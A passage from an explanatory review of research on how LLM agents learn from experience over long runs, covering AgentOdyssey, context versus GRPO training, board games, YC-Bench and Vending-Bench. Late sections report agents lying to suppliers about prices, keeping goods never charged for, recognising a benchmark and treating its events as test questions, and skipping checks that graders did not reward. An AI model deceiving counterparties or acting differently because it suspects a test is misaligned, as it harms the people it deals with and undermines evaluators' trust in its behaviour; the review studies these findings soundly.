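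Measured token use follows the same pattern, with a smaller gap. In the main game that Zhang and colleagues used, GPT-5 averaged 51,857 tokens per step with full context and 6,818 with a 20-step window. Over 500 steps, that comes to about 26 million tokens versus 3.4 million. Each step in this game added only about 200 tokens to the full context, and both agents also read the instructions and the current observation at every step.

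Token counts exaggerate the difference in price between full context and a sliding window when the provider reuses its computation for unchanged text. This reuse helps full context most, because its beginning stays the same, while a sliding window drops its oldest step each time. A better agent may also finish sooner. In an easier game, GPT-5 with full context completed all 17 stages in 192 steps, using 4.3 million tokens. With a five-step window, it completed only 11 stages in 500 steps, using 1.2 million tokens.

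### How AgentOdyssey builds and tests its worlds

The worlds in *AgentOdyssey* start from a base game written by people. Language models then act as programmers and extend it. One generator adds places, objects and characters, another writes rules as code, and a third writes quests. Each can edit what the others produced so that, for example, a new recipe uses ingredients that exist in the world. The prompts include common-sense constraints, such as not putting a coral reef in a library, and constraints on difficulty.

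Generated code often contains errors, so the pipeline checks the code, lets agents play (including ones that choose actions at random), and sends any errors back for repair. This process can find a rule that crashes the game. People also test the games, which matters because a random player is unlikely to get far enough to discover that a late quest is impossible.

The generated worlds also keep some physical limits from the base game. An agent has two hands, and to write a note it must hold a pen in one and paper in the other. It may have to drop an object and remember where that object is. A short tutorial teaches the basic commands but deliberately omits some, which the agent has to try for itself.

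The main test game, *Remnant*, has 18 areas, 83 types of object, 13 types of character and a main quest of 24 stages. Agents play for 500 steps. Besides counting completed stages, Zhang and colleagues award supplementary points for side quests, exploration, crafting and defeating enemies. They also use four diagnostic tests:

- **World knowledge.** Multiple-choice questions ask about recipes, where objects are, how areas connect and how the world behaves. The agent answers before and after play.
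- **Episodic memory.** Multiple-choice questions ask about the agent's own run, such as which objects it dropped and in what order it did things.
- **Exploration.** This is the share of objects the agent has picked up or stored and the share of available actions it has tried.
- **Action diversity.** This measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions.

Action diversity is the entropy of the agent's choices, divided by its largest possible value:

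AD = −(Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log N

Here N is the number of available actions and *p*ᵢ is the share of choices that went to action *i*. An agent that always waits scores 0, and one that uses all 22 actions equally often scores 1. An agent that uses only four of them, equally often, scores log 4 / log 22 = 0.45.

A fall in diversity can show that an agent is stuck in a loop, but high diversity doesn't indicate skill, because random choices also produce it. In each of the four games added later, a small fine-tuned model had the highest diversity but completed fewer stages than GPT-5 with full context.

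Episodic memory scores are also hard to compare between agents, because each agent's questions come from its own run, and an agent that has done little has little to remember. Of three GPT-5 runs with a searchable store, the one with the lowest action diversity (0.17) had the best episodic memory score (84%).

### What helped in the generated games

GPT-5 did best with full context in *Remnant* and all five other generated games. The table shows completed stages of the main quest. The two middle agents also use GPT-5, while the fine-tuned one uses Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model.

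| Game (stages) | Full context | Searchable store and recent steps | Recent steps only | Fine-tuning and recent steps (Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remnant (24) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mark (17) | 17 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Metropolis (21) | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Saltglass (8) | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Quarantine (28) | 13 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Robot Kingdom (21) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average completion | 47.7% | 30.0% | 24.1% | 19.3% |

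Most of these results come from single runs, and a lead of one stage in one game means little. The consistency across games is better evidence. If the three GPT-5 agents were equally good, the same one would come first in all six games by chance about once in 243 times. We can't tell from the last column whether fine-tuning is worse than full context, because the models differ so much.

With full context, GPT-5's score on the world knowledge test rose from 37% before play to 71% afterward. Without memory, it went from 34% to 32%. Most of the gain came in the first 300 steps, after which the agent explored little that was new. The gain shows that the necessary information had reached the context and that GPT-5 could find it there, but not that GPT-5 could plan with it.

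Longer windows also helped GPT-5 in *Remnant*.

| Steps kept | Stages | Supplementary points | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 32% |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 41% |
| 10 | 1 | 12 | 43% |
| 20 | 1 | 21 | 50% |
| All 500 | 3 | 13 | 71% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance rises with memory size. This holds for main quest stages and world knowledge, but the agent earned far more supplementary points with the 20-step window than with full context, and reached seven areas instead of four. Someone who values exploration as much as the main story could reasonably prefer the shorter memory, which also used about an eighth of the tokens.

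Including recent steps in the prompt also made the searchable store more useful. With the store alone, GPT-5 completed one stage in *Remnant* and its action diversity was 0.31. With the last five steps added, it completed two stages and its diversity rose to 0.70. A search can return five similar moments without showing what the agent has just done. For example, an agent that needs five logs may retrieve five entries about picking up logs and still not know that it already has three.

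Extra reflection and summaries did not help the reasoning models. GPT-5's full-context agent completed three stages without them and two when either was added. Reflection more than doubled the tokens per step, and the longer record filled the context window before the run ended. Zhang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already reflect before they act, so a separate step adds little. The missing stage is only weak evidence against summaries, because the agent that used them also used 29% fewer tokens and earned 19 supplementary points instead of 13.

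The researchers also tested other models with full context in *Remnant*. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with five stages, compared with three for GPT-5 and two for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No model came close to the human score of nine, but these results are from early 2026, and much stronger models have appeared since. In *Mark*, however, both people and GPT-5 finished the quest.

A language model may also find it easier to play a game that a similar model wrote. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 for their generators, so GPT-5 might share some of the assumptions behind the quests. Any such advantage was too small to put GPT-5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

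Judging by the records of play, missing information was probably only part of the problem. Agents left behind objects unrelated to their current goal, even ingredients for something important. Some kept trying to leave during combat despite repeated messages that the game did not allow it, including agents that had all those messages in context. Several enemies follow a fixed pattern, such as waiting for one turn and attacking for three, but only the full-context agent worked out even a crude response. No agent wrote down a recipe for later use, although the game allowed it.

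### Fine-tuning during the run

Qwen3-4B was too weak for *Remnant*, so Zhang and colleagues compared the model's forms of memory in *Mark*, which has 14 areas, 49 types of object, easier recipes and weaker enemies. They also removed the side quests. Before playing, the model answered 9.1% of the world knowledge questions correctly.

| Agent, all Qwen3-4B | Stages (of 17) | World knowledge afterward | Episodic memory |
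|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and recent steps | 7 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Recent steps only | 6 | 26.4% | 22.1% |
| Searchable store | 1 | 33.6% | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuning and summaries | 1 | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 0 | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuning and reflection | 0 | 1.8% | 0% |
| Full context | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The researchers see the first row as evidence that the weights acted as long-term memory and consolidated the agent's experience. This seems too strong, because the trained agent beat the one with only recent steps by one stage in a single run, and its world knowledge score fell. The trained agent did explore ten areas while the other explored only two, so training may still have improved some habit that the questions do not measure. Repeated runs would show whether that difference was luck.

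Recent steps made a much larger difference than fine-tuning did, but including them also changed the training schedule. The harness trained the model on one example after every step when recent steps were left out, and on five examples after every fifth step when they were included. Some of the improvement from zero stages to seven could therefore come from the less frequent training.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low question scores to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys older abilities. The agent may also have become worse at answering in the required form, since it had trained only on game actions. The same problem probably affects the full-context row. An agent that could answer but knew nothing would get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the long prompt left the model unable to take the test properly.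 By the end of the game, the model was also repeating a single action.

Reinforcement learning did no better in *Remnant*. Qwen3-4B completed no stages when trained with a single copy of the world and one stage with 16 copies. Qwen3-4B with no memory also completed one stage. The reward came mostly from milestones that the model rarely reached, so training had little to reinforce.

The full-context agents in *Mark* differ only in their model, and GPT-5 finished all 17 stages while Qwen3-4B finished none. With only recent steps in context, GPT-5 finished 11 and Qwen3-4B finished 6. The best place to keep experience therefore depends on the model. Full context suits a model that can find what it needs among tens of thousands of tokens, but a model that can't may do better with a small window.

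### Context, weights or both

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared learning through context and weights more systematically. They arranged 109 existing tasks into four streams, so that an agent could use what it learned from one task in the next:

- 22 reported problems in xarray, a software library
- 21 tasks involving files in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps
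- 22 measurements in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory
- 44 faulty queries to one financial database

The model, Qwen3.5-9B, makes 16 separate attempts at a task, learns from them, tries the same task again and then moves on. Only the first 16 attempts at each task count, so the score measures how much learning from earlier tasks helps. The researchers ran every method on five orderings of the tasks in each stream.

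To learn through context, the agent rereads complete attempts from earlier tasks, including their outcomes. The harness keeps either the best attempt from every round, even if it failed, or only successful attempts. When the attempts reach the limit of 75,776 tokens, the harness either drops the oldest ones or stops adding new ones.

One way to change the weights was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. It compares each attempt's reward *r*ᵢ with the average of its group:

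*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*₁₆)

If four of the 16 attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, within limits that prevent large changes. If all 16 fail with the same reward, every *A*ᵢ is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

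The other way was SDPO, a form of self-distillation. A copy of the model receives the task along with a successful attempt, or with feedback on the failure if no attempt succeeded. Training moves the agent's word-by-word predictions toward those of this copy.

The table gives success rates in percent. In the context-only row and the two combined rows, the harness keeps only successful attempts and stops adding more when the allowance runs out.

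| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

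Context helped much more than weight updates did, and it needed no training. The extra 2.2 points from adding GRPO are less certain. Over the five task orders, the difference ranged from −0.6 to +6.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.3. But GRPO also raised the average under the three other ways of managing context, by 1.1, 2.4 and 6.3 points. In the last case, it improved the result in all 20 combinations of stream and order. Adding GRPO to context probably helps somewhat, but much less than context does on its own.

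SDPO's poor results are limited evidence about self-distillation in general, because the two methods had different training schedules. GRPO had eight updates per task and SDPO had three, but SDPO received 50% more attempts. Mirtaheri and colleagues rightly describe the comparison as one between complete procedures.

The large gain from context is partly due to how similar the tasks were. The AppWorld stream has seven task templates with three variants each, and ScienceWorld has only two kinds of measurement, so an old solution may need only a few changes. On the database, where context raised success by just 4 points, GRPO alone did about as well. The agent also needed few examples. In the xarray stream, when the harness admitted failed attempts too and stopped at the limit, the context held only about three earlier tasks by the end, but success still averaged 35.6%, compared with 13.4% without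 learning.

### When experience encourages shortcuts

The agents that reread earlier attempts searched the xarray code less, looked up fewer app instructions and surveyed the laboratory less often. This makes sense, because the code and the apps are the same from task to task. But the agents also began to skip checks that depended on the current task. On the last database task in one stream, all 16 attempts by the context-only agent submitted an answer without running a query first, while all 16 attempts without learning ran one.

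In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people, including the one who had paid it. On its first attempt, a context-only agent found the three roommates, wrongly asked each for $31.25 and submitted. On its first attempt, an agent that combined context with GRPO calculated $119 / 4 = $29.75 and checked the three requests before submitting. Across 16 attempts, the context-only agent succeeded 10 times and the combined agent succeeded every time.

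Adding GRPO generally restored some of these checks but not the unnecessary searching. On the database, the share of attempts that started with a query fell early in the stream and then recovered. Reinforcement learning could produce this pattern because an attempt that skips a needed check is more likely to fail, and training then makes the shortcut less likely. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that they have not shown that the checks caused the better scores. They could test this by preventing one group of agents from checking and requiring another to check.

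A grader can also pass agents that take a shortcut. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to measure the melting point of chocolate and choose a box according to whether it was above −10°C. Four agents took readings of 10, 54, 161 and 33°C. Three of the readings came from the pot, but all four agents passed. Measuring carefully brought no extra reward here, so an agent that learns from rewards would have no reason to take more care.

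The researchers also took the final agents from one task order and removed either their stored attempts or their trained weights. On tasks the agents had already seen, keeping both was best in all eight comparisons. In three of the four streams, the trained weights alone still beat the original model, so they had retained something useful, possibly the answers to those tasks. Stored attempts from any other stream helped with xarray and hurt with AppWorld. An agent that moves between environments may need to decide when not to use its old experience.

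### People and agents learning the same games

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared how the play of 32 people and four agent designs changed with practice. The agent designs turn past games into written rules, strategies or other reusable lessons. The games were Four in a Row, Othello on a six-by-six board, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge.

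Each game has a tempting but often poor move. In Othello, it is to flip as many discs as possible, and in CircleCat, it is to block the cell nearest the cat. The researchers used solvers or scoring rules to judge every legal move, and then measured how much better the player's move was than the tempting one. If V(*a*) is the value of move *a*, they convert the values into shares that add up to 1:

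P(*a*) = exp(V(*a*)/τ) / Σ exp(V(*a′*)/τ)

The score for a turn is P(chosen move) − P(tempting move). Suppose three moves have values of 2, 1 and 0, the tempting move is the worst, and τ is 1. The values of P are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so choosing the best move scores 0.58 and choosing the tempting one scores 0. A second measure counts how often the player avoids the tempting move when a much better one is available.

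People improved quickly on the game-specific measures. Between their first three games and their last three, all 12 Four in a Row players came to agree more often with the solver, and all nine CircleCat players got better at lengthening the cat's escape route. Ten of the 11 Othello players made better choices in critical positions, but only seven improved at keeping more moves available than their opponent, which could easily be chance. The players reported no recent experience with the games, but some may have been relearning what they once knew.

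The agents improved for short stretches and then often lost the gains. The main text gives 128 games per agent, but the learning curves use 75. By either count, most agents played far more games than the people, who averaged 22 each.

Win rates hardly changed for humans or agents. The median human player won none of the first ten Four in a Row games and one of the last ten, and showed no change in the other two games. For somebody who played only 11 games, the first ten and last ten share nine, so the comparison could barely detect improvement. Three agent designs never won, and the fourth won one early game each of Four in a Row and CircleCat but no late games. Section 2's definition of adaptation requires better results, so the human evidence meets it only if better moves count as a result.

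### From experience to behaviour

Guo and colleagues describe four places where experience can fail to change behaviour:

1. **Simulation.** The agent cannot work out what a move will do. In its fiftieth game of Four in a Row, one agent announced that a move completed a vertical line of four, but the game continued and it lost.
2. **Evaluation.** The agent knows the possible moves but cannot judge where they lead. In Othello, an agent with two legal moves correctly noted that it should work through the consequences. It later had to pass twice and lost by 12 discs to 24.
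3. **Turning advice into a procedure.** The agent has a useful principle but does not apply it in time. One CircleCat agent's notes recommended closing the gaps shared by several escape routes. It waited until the cat was next to the edge.
4. **Learning across games.** The agent records a failure and then repeats it. In the next game, the same agent added to its notes but let the cat escape through the same cell.

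This account helps explain why an agent can write sensible advice and still play badly. If the agent miscalculates where a piece will land, more strategic advice won't help much. The CircleCat agent is a real example of the problem from section 2, where an agent notes that the blue key works but keeps picking up the yellow one.

The cases are only illustrations, and some could belong to more than one level. For example, the Othello position may already have been lost with two moves left, in which case the error came earlier. Guo and colleagues also use this game as an example of failing to learn from earlier mistakes. An experiment could separate the levels by giving the agent a program that shows the board after each possible move. If the agent then played well, simulation was the problem, and if it still ignored its own advice, the cause was at a later level.

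### Agreement, and how open the worlds are

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Mirtaheri and colleagues both suggest that detailed past experience in the context is a strong starting point, at least for a model that can use it. Qwen3.5-9B benefited from a long context, while the performance of the smaller Qwen3-4B collapsed. Their contexts also differed, because the Qwen3.5-9B agent reread selected attempts at similar tasks, while Qwen3-4B's context contained everything it had done, including its mistakes.

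They differ on weight updates. Training brought little clear benefit in the generated games, while GRPO helped in all four task streams. The streams gave GRPO 32 attempts at each task and a grade for each attempt, which suits reinforcement learning much better than a long game with rare rewards. The results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that weight updates will be harder to use where an agent gets only one attempt.

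Guo and colleagues did not compare a full record with other kinds of memory, so their results are not evidence for or against this ranking. The results do fit the other evidence that an agent can have the right information and not act on it. The agents in *Remnant* repeated forbidden actions while the warnings were still in their context.

Only *AgentOdyssey* uses something close to an open world.

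| | AgentOdyssey | Context and weights | Board games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules to discover | many | some details of each environment | none |
| Goals | main quest and side quests | one per task | win the game |
| Events without the agent | yes | few or none | the opponent's moves |
| Reset | none during the game | after every attempt | after every game |
| Limit | 500 steps | 5 to 40 turns per attempt | one game |
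| Rule change during the run | no | no | no |

The last row may matter when choosing between context and weights. If a yellow key stops working, an agent can add a correction to its context or delete an old note. It cannot find and delete a single fact in its weights, so it would have to train until the new behaviour replaced the old. A method that does well while the rules stay the same could therefore be slow to recover when they change.

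## Long runs in games and simulated businesses

Most of the runs described so far ended within a few hundred steps, so early decisions had little time to help or harm the agent. Long games and simulated businesses can last thousands of steps. Their designers usually score each run with one number, such as the level a player reached or the money left in an account. This makes agents easy to compare, but an agent can score well without adapting.

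### Games

BALROG is a set of six games that researchers assembled in 2024 to test language models as players. The research organisation Epoch AI explains on its methods page, *BALROG*, that the games range from BabyAI, in which an agent follows simple instructions for a few dozen steps, to NetHack, which can take thousands. NetHack players explore a dungeon whose layout is new in every game, and death is permanent. According to *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark described below, BALROG's key finding was that frontier models still struggled significantly with longer tasks.

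According to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, the harness turned the game's screen into a written description of the surroundings, the inventory and the character's condition, and it accepted commands in words, such as "north". This spared the model from reading the screen, but the model still had to decide where to go and what to fight.

BALROG scores NetHack by the highest dungeon level and experience level that the agent reaches. This score doesn't show whether the agent survived by learning from its mistakes or hurried downstairs and reached a respectable depth before something killed it. NetHack's rules are also decades old and well documented, so a model may know a good strategy before its first move, though it can't yet know the layout of the dungeon.

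Minecraft's rules are also public, and Yuan and colleagues' comparison of Voyager, OpenKAGE and a simple planner showed that the harness greatly affects results. A score in either game therefore measures the combined effect of the model, the harness and some prior knowledge.

### A simulated startup

Simulated businesses reduce this problem a little, because their designers can invent a new world and give every model the same simple harness. YC-Bench (He et al.) tests decisions whose results arrive late. The agent runs a startup for a simulated year, beginning with $200,000, eight employees and a monthly payroll. On each turn, it can accept contracts, assign staff to them and advance the clock.

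Finishing a contract brings in money and makes the assigned employees more productive, but it raises their salaries. It also builds trust with the client, which can cut the work on that client's later contracts by up to half. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the advertised reward.

About a third of the clients are adversarial. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples, and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. These clients pay well, so the agent can't identify them by price and has to infer who they are from its own failures. The harness shows the agent only its last 20 turns, plus a notepad that stays in the prompt all year.

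He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each, with a different random seed each time. Five models finished above $200,000 on average, but only three did so consistently: Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4. The table also includes three other models whose behaviour the researchers examined closely.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankruptcies (of 3) | Notes written per 100 turns | Contracts at once |
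|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 adapted in the sense used here. Its early notes recorded how long contracts really took. By about turn 25 it had listed clients to avoid, and it spent the rest of the year working out which clients to favour. In one run, however, it accepted a contract in August from a client on its own blacklist. The three best models took adversarial contracts at about a quarter of the rate of the next-best model. These contracts made up 32% of the market, and half of all the models took them at a higher rate than that.

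Gemini 3 Flash did almost none of this. It used the same four commands on every turn, assigned all eight employees to each contract, and accepted 12 adversarial contracts, all of which failed. It still nearly doubled its money, so someone who saw only the final balance might have concluded that it had learned to run the business.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 had the opposite problem. They noted useful lessons but did not act on them. In one run, Sonnet wrote on turn 7 that it should take one contract at a time, then accepted four on turn 8. Grok noted that it had a month of money left. Later, with six days left, it accepted a contract from a client for whom it had never completed one.

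Sonnet may have been following instructions when it broke its own rule, behaviour that He et al. describe as a gap between reasoning and execution. Every agent's system prompt included instructions to run several contracts at once when possible, and to start a second one before advancing the clock, which contradicted Sonnet's rule. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, though, since the other models received the same one and mostly worked on one to three contracts at a time.

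The researchers also report that notepad use was the strongest predictor of success. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between how often a model wrote notes and how much money it made is about 0.66. A stronger model might both write more notes and run a better business, so this doesn't show that the notes caused the success. Sonnet wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but finished with less than a tenth as much money. The agents could also look up each client's record of successes and failures at any time, so they didn't need notes to spot the bad clients. Taking the notepad away from Claude Opus 4.6 would be a better test of whether notes help.

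Showing the agents more of their history helped only up to a point. On YC-Bench, He and colleagues tested four models with windows of 20, 30, 40 and 50 turns. Three did best with 30 and GPT-5.4 did best with 20, and all four did worse with longer windows. But in the generated game *Remnant*, GPT-5 completed the most stages with its full history. The two results may not conflict, since YC-Bench lets an agent look up most facts about the company when it needs them. With only three runs per setting, chance could also have affected the results a lot.

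Three runs are also too few to rank the leaders. Claude Opus 4.6 made $750,000 in one run, so its other two must have averaged about $1.53 million. Its $60,000 lead over GLM-5 is small compared with that spread, and is very weak evidence that it is the better model. The bankruptcy counts are just as rough, since a model that goes bankrupt half the time would still survive all three runs one time in eight.

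### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which came before YC-Bench, had agents run a simpler business, a simulated vending machine. They ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Each job was easy, but a run took more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that failed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in what the paper calls a "meltdown" loop. Claude tried to contact the FBI about the $2 daily fee in one early breakdown, which came up in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund of Andon Labs.

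Agents rarely recovered from these loops. Petersson found no clear correlation between the failures and the point at which the context window filled up, so running out of context may not explain them. The agent's own mistakes, once in the record, may have led to more mistakes, as they did in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues with running totals.

In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves goods from storage to the vending machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods, and even trusted ones can go out of business. Deliveries can arrive late, and customers can demand refunds. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily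 fee for more than ten days in a row. The harness includes tools for taking notes and setting reminders. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second, with an average of $14,428 over six runs, and says it cost about an eighth as much to run as Astra. Claude Opus 5 scored $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The best scores have risen by about $820 a month.

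These are large improvements, but there is room for more. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year, about four times what GPT-6 Astra made. This estimate is weaker evidence than a score from people who had played.

In early 2025, every model had runs that collapsed, but the leading agents no longer seem to collapse. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, with no sign of getting worse. This supports the rival view from section 1 that at least the part of the problem due to length would fade as models improved.

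It is less clear that the agents have become better at adapting. The best models also buy at good prices, according to Andon Labs, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. An agent can learn to bargain well in training, but to replace a supplier that has gone out of business, it has to respond to events during the run. Both abilities raise the agent's balance, so a higher balance alone doesn't show which one improved.

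Some agents also raised their profits by lying. Andon Labs quotes an email that Claude Opus 5.5 sent on day 200 of a run. The model had multiplied the prices it really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it paid $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false quote. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so memory lapses don't count. The agent that invented the day-200 prices was using its experience, though presumably in a way that few business owners would want, and the final balance doesn't distinguish this from honest bargaining.

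### What a final balance can show

Early choices can determine the outcome of a whole run. In YC-Bench, the balances of the best and worst models began to diverge after about 60 days. The successful agents concentrated on one or two clients and gained their trust. They then had less work to do on each contract, which let them complete more contracts and gain more trust. An agent that picked the right clients by luck, or already knew that loyal customers are valuable, would have gained the same advantage without learning from its failures.

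The turn-by-turn record makes this explanation less likely for Claude Opus 4.6. The model changed how it treated the adversarial clients after their contracts went wrong, and it recorded the reason in its notes. The averages on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard provide no such evidence. Andon Labs could come closer to providing it by running the same year twice, with a supplier going out of business in only one of the runs, and comparing what the agent orders afterwards.

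Variation between runs makes small differences in the final balance hard to interpret. Andon Labs lists GPT-6 Astra at $15,515 ± $1,074 and Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094. If the margins are standard errors, Astra's lead is about 1.8 standard errors of the difference. If they are standard deviations between runs, the lead is about four standard errors. Either way, Opus 5 in second place is hard to separate from Grok 4.6 in fifth, at $9,047 ± $1,604.

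Ranking agents by final balance can even favor one that does very little. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start real businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first results, from December. Three models ran five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it made no sales. A business run by another model made four sales and lost $177. An agent that spent nothing would have finished ahead of them all. Seventy-seven hours is very little time to build a business, so these results show more about the measure than about the agents.

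The agent may also recognise the genre, or even the specific test. Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 while running its vending machine, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. The model recalled from the paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It therefore started with part of a rule that agents are meant to infer from sales.

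Despite this knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were test questions, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have made it timid, but there was no comparison run in which it believed the business was real. Prior knowledge can apparently hurt as well as help, so a low balance is no better than a high one at showing whether an agent can adapt. One remedy would be to keep the vending machine but give customers unusual habits that no paper describes.

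### Worlds built around hidden rules

Another approach is to make discovering the rules the whole task. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSEYARENA*, built four environments whose rules vary from task to task but stay fixed within each one:

- **Lights.** The agent must switch on every light, but each switch works only if a hidden condition on the other lights is met.
- **Trading.** The agent buys and sells stocks whose prices depend on published factors through hidden weights.
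- **Energy.** The agent runs a power grid for 120 days. The output of wind and solar power follows hidden cycles of 15 to 25 days.
- **Software.** The agent installs packages until a project runs, and installing one may change or remove others.

The limit was 200 steps in the lights environment and 120 in the others. The researchers ran 30 tasks per environment and repeated the tests with the rules written in the prompt. The table shows average profit for trading and average success rates for the other environments.

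| | Lights | Trading | Energy | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, rules hidden | 81.7% | +92.6% | 25.0% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rules hidden | 44.2% | +67.7% | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rules given | 100% | +135.5% | 16.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5, rules hidden | 28.3% | +17.3% | 23.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5, rules given | 100% | +132.0% | 13.3% | 96.7% |

Both models could solve every lights task when they knew the rules, so their failures came from not discovering the rules. This comparison is more informative than a final balance, which would show only that the agent had failed.

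In the energy task, by contrast, knowing the rules did not help either model, and people did poorly too. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to an inability to recognise cycles over long periods, but if that were the cause, knowing the rules should have helped. The agents also had to balance cost, carbon, stability and demand, which may be hard even for an agent that knows the cycles.

The harness probably made discovery harder. It kept the agent's past actions and the feedback on them, but dropped its earlier reasoning, so an agent that had formed a theory about the lights on step 30 would have to work it out again on step 31. In the trading game, a short program that refitted a linear regression every day made an average profit of 197%, more than twice what people made. The agents could only buy and sell, so they couldn't run such a program. With a coding tool, a current model could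 probably write one.

Xu and colleagues also examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro. In 38 of them the agent explored too narrowly, in 27 it failed to use evidence it had already gathered, and in 13 it repeated invalid actions. Poor planning played a part in only two. Narrow exploration can leave an agent with an incomplete rule. For example, if a light needs one neighbour on and another off, an agent that succeeds right after switching on the first may never notice the second condition, and its rule then fails later for no apparent reason.

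Giving the agents more steps brought little improvement after an early period of exploration. Models that more often repeated an unproductive action in the same situation also succeeded less often. Gemini 3 Pro had a 10% success rate on a harder version of the software tasks, which can take over 1,000 steps. The harder tasks also have more complicated rules, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

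### Locked into early assumptions

In *ULTRAHORIZON*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of run length. In their main environment, the agent moves around a grid of letters, and each letter changes the agent's score or energy according to a hidden rule. For instance, landing on an A earns two points if the number of steps so far is divisible by three and loses one point otherwise. In the other environments, the agent transforms sequences of letters or breeds alien organisms with three sets of genes. At the end, the agent submits a description of the rules, which a language model grades. People scored higher than all five models tested.

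The researchers varied the number of letters on the grid from one to five and set no limit on how long GLM-4.5 could explore. Each fully correct rule was worth 20 points. They report the score as a share of the maximum, and the last row converts it back into points.

| Hidden rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum | 34.4% | 14.1% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Points earned | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

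The last row doesn't support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that agents struggle to sustain their reasoning over long runs and that the difficulty of each rule matters less. With two or more rules, GLM-4.5 earned the same number of points each time, and its percentage fell only because the maximum rose. On average, it learned about a quarter of one rule, however many there were to find. It scored only 34% when there was a single rule, so the rules were evidently hard for it.

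Their evidence on how agents explore is more convincing. When agents could choose when to stop, DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls in the genetics laboratory from about 71 to 12 and its score rose slightly, so it had apparently learned nothing from the extra experiments. GLM-4.5 did not improve reliably with more steps either. On the grid, its score peaked at 7.3 with 125 steps and was 6.6 with 150. In the laboratory, it did best with the smallest limit, 25 steps.

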